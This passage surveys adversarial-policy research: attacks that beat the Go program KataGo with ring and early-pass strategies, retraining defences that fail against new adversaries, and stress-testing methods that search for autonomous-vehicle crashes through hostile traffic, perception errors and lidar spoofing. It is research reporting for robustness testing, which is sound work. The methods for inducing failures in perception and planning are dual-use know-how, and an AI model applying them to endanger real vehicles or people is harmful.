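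E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

- sₜ is the state of the game at time t.
- aₜ is the adversary's action, which π selects.
- sₜ₊₁ is the next state, which depends on both aₜ and the frozen victim's action.
- R is the adversary's reward. Gleave and colleagues gave it only at the end of a contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.
- γ is a discount, 0.99 in these experiments, that makes later rewards count slightly less.
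- E is the average over all the chance events in the game and in both players' choices.

The attacker can take only legal actions and can't directly alter the victim's observations or software. They have only black-box access to the victim, but can play against it as often as they like and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the victim is frozen, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop training it.

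The objective rewards any win, including one that comes from being the stronger player, which would reveal little about the victim's flaws. Researchers therefore look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats ordinary opponents, and ordinary opponents beat the adversary.

### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of one another. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of contests. The adversarial blocker won 86%, with less than 3% as much training as the victim. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

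To find out why, the researchers masked the runner's view of the blocker. They replaced the blocker's joint positions, which the runner normally receives, with fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. But it won 99% of the time against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning almost entirely because of what the runner saw of it.

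Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of contests in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victim. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of contests against some victims, so an adversary's win rate in that game means little unless it is compared with theirs.

The attack was much weaker in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of contests, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having only 15 joint positions to manipulate instead of 24. But a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple, and the experiment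 doesn't separate the two explanations.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in the running game to around 10%. The retrained runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, although mixing normal opponents into the training reduced this problem. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They won in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining may have removed the original weakness but left a more ordinary one.

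These victims played worse than people would, and better players might not have such flaws. Researchers were able to test this with the Go program KataGo.

### Two attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program whose neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits it is far stronger than any human.

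Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave their attacker slightly more access than in the robot games. In this grey-box setting, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The adversarial policy used this access to predict KataGo's replies while searching for its own moves. It trained only on its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones and moving on to stronger ones with more search.

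The first adversary exploited the rules for ending and scoring a game. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered doomed stones through the rest of the board. KataGo passed as though it had won, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

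The win looks like a technicality because human players would have agreed to remove the doomed stones. Wang and colleagues reply that they used rules KataGo had trained under and switched off its features for human-style play. But the attack was fragile. It rarely worked when KataGo searched with 16 or more visits per move, and a hand-written rule against early passing defeated it in all 1,000 test games.

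The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a much more serious flaw. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 95.7% against the patched one. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. The adversary won despite being a weak player, ranking as a novice on a public Go server and losing to one of the researchers, a novice at Go.

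### A ring of stones

The adversary first places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates. The group appears lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary slowly builds a second wall around the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere. Eventually the adversary fills the last empty point beside the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could have escaped by capturing the small group first, an easy move for an amateur to find.

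In a typical game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring but did not. In many games, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

The ring seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of the network then evaluated the position very differently. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned to estimate a group's safety from local patterns, which fails when a large group loops back on itself.

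More search helps, but not reliably. Of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. But an adversary that had trained against deeper search set traps further in advance. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo at 1 million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given 1 billion.

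### Other programs and human attackers

The same adversary also beat Go programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

The attack transferred much more successfully when a person carried it out. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs, including ELF OpenGo,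 FineArt and Sai.

The low automated transfer rates therefore understated how common the weakness was among the programs. Wang and colleagues take the human wins as evidence that the adversary had learned a general strategy, not just a specific sequence of moves. A person could presumably also adapt that strategy to each program better than an adversary that modeled every opponent as KataGo. However, the human players were skilled, so their wins don't show that a beginner could do the same.

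### Three attempted defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often the adversaries won. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, with that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computation |
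|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
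| Same | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo to resist ring attacks by starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions with such an attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits of search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

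Tseng and colleagues beat a later version, the December 2023 network, with a modified ring attack and a new "gift" attack that didn't use a ring. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack was much less effective against deeper search. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the researchers then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, longer ring. Their adversary had used 3,671 GPU-days of computation, but all except about 293 had gone into earlier adversaries. An attacker who already has a working attack may therefore need relatively little computation to update it.

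Tseng and colleagues also trained a victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. With a modest amount of search, the victims usually beat every adversary they had already met. But the final adversary still won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits, again with a ring.

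A defence also has to stop adversaries it wasn't trained against, so the researchers trained a new adversary from an early version of the original. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, describes attacks on the defended programs as needing more computation than attacks on the undefended KataGo, which is true at high search. At low search, however, the new adversary learned to win sooner than the original had. The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo beat the defended version in 66% of games.

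KataGo and the other affected programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. If Wu's explanation was right, a transformer might do better because it can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

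So convolution can't be the only cause. But this victim had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo, and the adversary used over four times as much computation as the victim. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an adversary could beat a fully trained transformer with little computation.

### Newer networks and other games

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games from each of 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The original adversary beat an ordinary convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. This is a substantial improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's first defence had also looked excellent until someone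 trained a new adversary against it. The 720 games also cover only 24 positions, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar rings than 720 games from different positions would be.

According to KataGo's training site, a larger type of network introduced in May 2024 should be much stronger than the type that Tseng and colleagues attacked. In August 2026 the project released a transformer design. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, praises the design in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* for making fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but this praise concerns ordinary play. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against either type, so it is unknown whether the weakness remains.

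Other researchers have extended the method beyond Go. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models that learn by predicting sequences of moves. Its attacker plays only legal moves, choosing the one most likely to make the model reply with an illegal move. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations that cause a victim to fail and needs no trained opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks through a neutral agent in settings with more than two parties.

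### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo shows that a system can be far better than any human on average and still lose consistently to an opponent that a novice can beat. Ordinary use was a poor way to discover this. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attacks.

One counterexample shows that average strength does not guarantee worst-case strength, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. The affected Go programs probably all learned by similar forms of self-play, which may rarely produce large rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, might give better results, but they did not test these alternatives in Go.

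The evidence that patches fail against new attacks is also strong but limited. All three defences lost to adversaries trained against them. However, the attackers could query a frozen victim without limit, and a program that kept learning during the attack might be harder to beat. KataGo's developers also devoted less than 1% of training games to the problem. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so faster ways of finding attacks could make this defence much more thorough. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

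Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. A successful attack puts an upper limit on that amount, but a failed attack is weaker evidence because the search for an adversary may have gone badly. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly and the victim looked robust, but the final adversary later beat all three of those victims, even when they searched deeply.

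## What carries over from games to real sensing

KataGo lost to opponents that only made legal moves and never interfered with its input. In principle, a driver or pedestrian could similarly make a self-driving car fail just by moving unusually. But a road differs from a Go board in several ways that affect how easily someone could find and carry out such an attack.

### How a road differs from a board

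KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, so all its mistakes are mistakes of judgement. A car has to estimate its surroundings from noisy sensor readings. This makes crude attacks easier than they are in Go, because an attacker can also target the sensors, for example by using a laser to make a lidar detect a wall that isn't there. But noise also makes finely tuned attacks less reliable. One of the patterns that Jia and colleagues printed, for example, worked far less often from a distance when the sign was low.

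Imperfect perception also changes how a car drives even without an attack. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) trained driving programs in a simulator, first with a perfect overhead map and then with a degraded one, closer to what sensors provide. After the switch, one program drove far more cautiously and covered much less distance, and its collision rate fell sharply. An attack developed against a planner with a perfect map may therefore exploit behaviour that the real car doesn't show.

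A Go adversary chooses from at most 361 points or passes, and every move happens as intended. An attacker on the road has far more options and can ignore traffic law, but the attack is less likely to go as planned. AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that other drivers can't add noise to arbitrary pixels in a car's camera image or make a building disappear. Flooding a lidar comes closer to that kind of control because it can remove a car from the point cloud, but the equipment in the high-speed tests sometimes lost the lidar's signal.

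The biggest obstacle for a road attacker is the time, labour and risk that each trial involves. The ring adversary's training took about 2,200 GPU-days, but no game put anyone at risk or needed a person to set it up. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight people spent half a day preparing a single pedestrian scenario on a test track and another half day on about 25 runs. At that pace, a million runs would take 20,000 working days. An attacker can avoid some road trials by practising on similar software and hoping that the attack transfers, and a manufacturer can run its own software in a simulator.

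Vehicle software also changes over time, while the Go programs stayed fixed during each attack. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against a late version of KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not a much earlier one. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original adversary until the adversary was trained further. Updates can therefore make an attack harder to maintain without removing the underlying weakness. Between updates, cars of the same model presumably run much the same software, so an attack that works on one should work on many. The evidence about updates comes only from Go, because none of the road experiments described earlier repeated an attack after an update.

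A road attacker has an easier task than a Go adversary, which has to win the game. The road attacker needs only one dangerous moment, or may be satisfied with an unnecessary stop. Wong and colleagues found that attacks meant to stop a car often generalise across driving programs, while other goals need more tailoring to each program. Graded outcomes also help a computer search for attacks, because a near miss shows that the search is getting closer. The KataGo adversary, by contrast, lost almost every game at first, so it had to start against weak opponents. However, graded outcomes also mean that testers have to decide which bad outcomes count.

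KataGo's network and search choose each move directly, while a perception error in a car usually has to get through a tracker, a planner and a controller before it affects the driving. This generally makes an attack harder, as in the experiments where the tracker or a GPS rule stopped the error. But a car that remembers signs is easier to fool with a false one. The extra modules can also fail themselves, and some planners do so even when perception is nearly perfect.

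### Searching for a likely crash

Adaptive stress testing is a safety-testing method that works much like an adversarial policy. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure and demonstrates it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. The tester treats the system as a black box and trains an agent to control whatever is uncertain in the simulated environment. Unlike a Go adversary, this agent loses reward for improbable actions.

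*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h).

- The state is the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car.
- The action is six numbers per pedestrian at each step. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, and four add errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
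- The reward is 0 for a collision. Each step before that costs log(1 + M), where M measures how far the action is from average behaviour, which means walking straight on with no measurement error. A run that ends without a collision costs 10,000, plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian.

The large penalty pushes the agent to find a collision, and the small ones push it towards the least surprising collision. Koren and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a tree search in three scenarios, and both methods found collisions in all of them. Reinforcement learning needed 0.8 to 1 million simulator steps. The tree search needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion, although these figures allow for 100 repeated searches. The paper's statement that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many steps is true for two scenarios, but the figure for the third is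 43%.

In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the crash because they had turned towards the car, so the engineers had nothing to fix. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road. The obvious fix for this flaw is to have the car watch the pavement too.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to look for crashes that were the car's fault. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance and a proper response when the distance is too short. For a car travelling at v₁ behind another at v₂, with the response time set to zero as in their experiment, the minimum is

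d = max(0, v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂))

Here b₁ is the braking required of the car behind, and b₂ is the hardest braking possible for the car in front. Corso and colleagues set both to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. A car travelling at 25 mph towards a stationary one then needs a gap of about 9 metres. A response time of half a second would add at least 5 metres, so these settings affect which crashes the tester attributes to the car.

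The original search had mostly found crashes in which the car did nothing wrong. The new search counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In most crashes found with the new reward, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, measurement errors led it to drive into a pedestrian without stopping. Corso and colleagues also tried rewarding crashes that differed from those already found, because the original search kept returning to pedestrians who walked into a stopped car.

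Lee also describes a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A manufacturer could use it to compare software before and after an update.

### Hostile traffic

Other vehicles can be adversaries too. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained an agent to control simulated traffic and make an autonomous car crash on a three-lane motorway. The agent received the position and speed of the car and the vehicles around it. Every 0.1 seconds, it could make each of the eight nearest vehicles change lane to the left or right, or set the vehicle's acceleration to one of 31 values between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. Its reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In one crash, three vehicles surrounded the car. This method is probably the closest driving counterpart to the Go attack,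 because the adversary uses only ordinary manoeuvres.

Standard reinforcement learning failed at this task because almost nothing in normal traffic affects whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues therefore trained only on moments when a crash was realistically possible. This "dense" reinforcement learning discarded 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs, and the agent then learned to cause crashes more often.

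Their main aim was to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, without having to simulate hundreds of millions of uneventful runs. They made dangerous manoeuvres more common and corrected for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the hostile test. If a sequence of manoeuvres is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

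The agent's only action was to set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a hostile manoeuvre. Its reward was 0 for a run without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty when the crash carried more weight in the estimate. The agent therefore learned to make the estimate precise, not to cause as many crashes as possible.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs with hostile traffic, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash-rate estimates from hostile and ordinary traffic agreed. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 runs with hostile traffic and 190 million with ordinary traffic.

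Feng and colleagues drove a real car running the open-source Autoware system around two test tracks with simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 20 million or more in ordinary traffic. Part of this reduction came from simplifying the traffic model to make the experiment practical. They expected the full model to need around 10,000 laps.

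P describes how people normally drive, so the estimated crash rate doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. The experiment also didn't test the car's perception of other traffic, because although the car had cameras, radar and lidar, its driving software received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio.

### Why an object list mainly tests the planner

Most trained adversaries for driving act on the list of objects that perception normally passes to the planner, not on an image or a point cloud. The program that Mohan and colleagues attacked, for example, receives 97 numbers: four describe the car's own motion, three describe the lane, 80 describe the ten nearest road users, and ten mark which of those entries are real. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. The short list is much easier to search, and the simulator doesn't have to render sensor data.

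The drawback is that the detector never runs. If the list is correct, any avoidable crash is the fault of prediction, planning or control. If the tester adds errors to the list, a crash shows that those errors would be dangerous, but not that any sticker, laser or patch of fog could produce them. Koren and colleagues let their adversary add measurement errors, but the most likely crashes involved almost none, because the pedestrians' movements mattered far more. Their adversary also couldn't remove a pedestrian from the list, as a successful hiding attack would.

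Two studies in SUMO, a traffic simulator, have similar limits. In *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), an adversary chooses when to interfere with a car's actions while the car turns left across traffic or joins a main road. Another driver could do this only with access to the car's controls. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the adversary and training the driving agent, like the repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go, and tests the result on a left turn.

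Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, came closer to testing the link between perception and planning. They looked for the smallest perception errors that would make a planner crash. The state was the true position of every car in a simulated scene. At each moment, the search could shift or rotate the perceived position of each car, or delete the car from the list. The objective was to

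maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0

Here y is the true scene, ŷ is the perceived scene, τ is the driving record, and m is a standard detection score that equals 1 for perfect perception. The value r is negative if the car breaks a driving rule, in this case by colliding.

The search began by deleting one car's detections for the whole run. If this caused a crash, the search found the shortest gap in detection that still caused one. It then restored detections at random, with small errors in position and angle, and kept each change that raised the score and still led to a crash. The method doesn't require access to the planner's parameters or an agent that learns a policy.

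Before the search, the researchers tuned the driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. The search still found crashes in all five scenarios. The table gives the results of the searches designed to maximise the standard detection score.

| Scenario | Detections missed | Average position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 31% | 6 cm | 0.81 |
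| Following a car that overtakes | 10% | under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 3% | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 4% | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 0.3% | 6 cm | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection out of 390, along with small errors in position and angle, caused a collision. Most of the attacks scored higher than 99% of the scenes in which the researchers had measured the real detector. A detector can therefore get an excellent average score and still make the few errors that cause a collision. These errors tended to occur when the cars were close together, and some misled the tracker by shifting a car's apparent position step by step.

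It's less clear how often such errors would happen. When Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes to the errors, crashes quickly became less common, although detection scores stayed high. The dangerous combinations seem to be isolated, so they may rarely occur by chance. An attacker would have to produce one through real sensors, with the right timing, and the study didn't test whether that is possible.

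### From the simulator to the track

Testing perception as well as planning requires simulated sensor data, which differ from real data. A simulated camera image depends on models of materials, lighting and the lens. Fremont and colleagues note that simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real sensor. A detector can therefore fail in simulation for reasons that don't apply on the road, or succeed only because the simulated scene is too clean. Lyu and colleagues, for example, had to retrain their detector on simulated scenes before they could measure the effect of their camouflage.

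One way to measure this gap is to run the same detector on matching real and simulated scenes, as Liao and colleagues did with coloured strips in camera images. Another is to compare how the whole car behaves. Fremont and colleagues built a detailed digital copy of a real track from lidar scans and photographs, then repeated simulated failures on the track itself with a car running Baidu Apollo.

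In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. The researchers sampled 1,294 combinations of starting time, walking distance and hesitation length. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in 2% of the simulations. The researchers repeated seven chosen cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. They called a case marginal if it was safe but similar to unsafe ones.

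| Simulated case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
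| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs based on unsafe simulations were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Only one of the other 15 runs was unsafe. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests, although with eight runs the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be from about 25% to 90%. It was much less reliable at predicting individual runs. In one marginal case, the car stayed 5.9 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but passed within 1.9 metres of the dummy on the track.

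Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. To reduce its influence, the researchers simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in both place and time. If one path is off by 1 metre at a single point, or the whole path is 1 second late, the distance is 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on this scale, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4.

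These figures combine all sources of error, so they don't show how much of the gap came from the cameras or the lidar. Some of it may have come from the road, since the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight slope correctly. Measuring the sensors' share would require comparing the detector's output on each real run with its output on the matching simulation.

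The six unsafe track runs also show why testing only the planner is not enough. Fremont and colleagues attribute four to planning, one to prediction and one to perception. In the planning failures, the car kept switching between giving way and going ahead. The only collision came from the perception failure, in which the software missed the pedestrian for at least a second. A test that gave the planner a perfect object list might have found the other five failures but would have missed this one.

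This study sampled pedestrian movements at random rather than using a trained adversary. An adversary may produce failures that transfer less well, because it can exploit any quirk of the simulator that leads to a crash. The isolated failures that Sadeghi and colleagues found would presumably be hard to reproduce on a track where the closest distance in one case ranged from 3 to 14 metres. To screen out such failures before booking a track, testers could change each simulated failure slightly and keep the ones that still end in a crash.

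### Attacks, methods and lessons

The claim that game attacks carry over to vehicles can mean that the attacks themselves transfer, that the methods of finding them transfer, or only that the general lesson does. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown an attack learned in a game causing a real vehicle's perception to fail. Nothing on a road corresponds to a ring of stones, so a more reasonable question is whether a manoeuvre learned against a simulated car can defeat a real one that relies on its own sensors. None of the driving studies above tested this. Feng and colleagues used a real car but virtual opponents, and Fremont and colleagues used a physical dummy but didn't train its movements.

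The best argument that such a manoeuvre could transfer is that simulated failures recurred on the track with a pedestrian who only hesitated. People also learned the ring strategy from Go game records and used it against programs the adversary had never trained on. However, the adversary itself rarely beat other Go programs, even though the board and rules were identical. By contrast, moving from a simulator to a road changes the sensors, the physics and often the software.

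The evidence that the search method transfers is much stronger. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested it on the software that controls a four-legged robot. They trained an adversary in simulation to make the robot fall by giving it misleading commands, falsifying its orientation readings or pushing it. The adversary lost reward for every moment the robot stayed up and gained some for tilting or shaking it. One of the controllers they attacked had been used in a demanding underground robotics competition, yet a sequence of small errors in its readings could make the robot fall on flat ground. They also demonstrated attacks on a real robot, but without pushes, which they could control only in simulation.

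At first the adversary tended to switch abruptly between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do, so the researchers penalised sudden changes. They also repeated the cycle of attack and defence with a simpler controller in simulation. They trained an adversary that could push the robot sideways in only one direction, then retrained the robot to withstand it. A new adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing from the side the robot hadn't been trained for. As in Go, retraining protected mainly against the attack used in training.

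The argument against relying on the method is that its results are only as good as the simulator, the reward and the search. The first stress tests found crashes that no car could have avoided. Feng and colleagues found that when their agent gathered its own training data, it could overlook some kinds of crash, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They corrected this by gathering the data with a fixed policy that made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time. If a search finds no failures, the reason may therefore be that the search was poor.

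Good average performance doesn't guarantee good performance against an opponent looking for weaknesses. This general lesson has the broadest support, because the same pattern appears in traffic-sign classifiers, Go programs, walking robots and driving planners. Wang and colleagues chose the Go program KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it had learned by playing against an opponent trying to win. Most driving software has had less practice against opponents, so it would be surprising if it had no weaknesses comparable to KataGo's.

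Finding a weakness doesn't show that anyone can exploit it on a road. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their adversary could practise without limit and had well over a hundred moves to set up its attack, while an encounter between a car and a pedestrian may last only a few seconds. A car can also slow down when its perception is uncertain, whereas KataGo had no equally safe move. Slowing down helps only if the car detects that uncertainty, and KataGo's confidence often stayed high until it was too late to recover.

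## Defences, certified bounds and how to test them

Engineers can defend a perception network by training it on attacks, cleaning its input, or adding a second program that raises an alarm. These defences often work well against the attacks their developers tried, but much less well against an attacker who knows about the defence. A few defences have mathematical proofs of robustness, but so far these cover only narrow kinds of attack.

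### Training on attacks and cleaning the image

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial inputs to the training data. In its full form, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(M_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here J measures the network's error. The inner step finds the most damaging change δ of size up to ε, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. The inner search has to run throughout training because each adjustment changes the network's weaknesses. This makes training slow but doesn't slow the network when the vehicle is driving.

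Input cleaning alters each image before it reaches the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Reducing the bit depth rounds brightness to fewer levels, and randomisation resizes the image or adds noise. A more elaborate method redraws the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, to remove the adversarial pattern.

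*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these defences using OpenPilot's network to estimate the distance to the car ahead in recorded drives, and YOLOv8 to detect stop signs. In the recorded drives, the researchers digitally altered the part of each frame that showed the car ahead. The most harmful attack was Auto-PGD, which follows the network's gradient over many steps and adjusts the step size along the way. The table gives the average distance error in metres under this attack. A positive error means that the network overestimated the distance.

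| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Added delay per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 | none |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | about 20 ms |
| Reduced bit depth | 28.9 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −0.2 | −11.6 | −21.3 | about 20 ms |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | none |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 | −1.1 | −3.9 | −3.8 | 1–2 s |

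Positive and negative errors cancel in these averages, so a figure near zero doesn't mean the individual estimates were accurate. The diffusion model did well at short range, but a car at 60 km/h travels 17 to 33 metres in the time the model takes to clean one image. Randomisation is fast but harmful even without a real attack. Plain random noise gave the undefended network an average error of only 0.1 metres at 60 to 80 metres, but with randomisation switched on, the car ahead seemed 24 metres too close.

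Mixed training looks like the best compromise, except that under plain noise the retrained network underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43 metres. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training sacrificed accuracy at long range, but under the other three attacks the same network's average error at that range was less than 1.5 metres. Researchers should repeat the plain-noise measurement before generalising from it.

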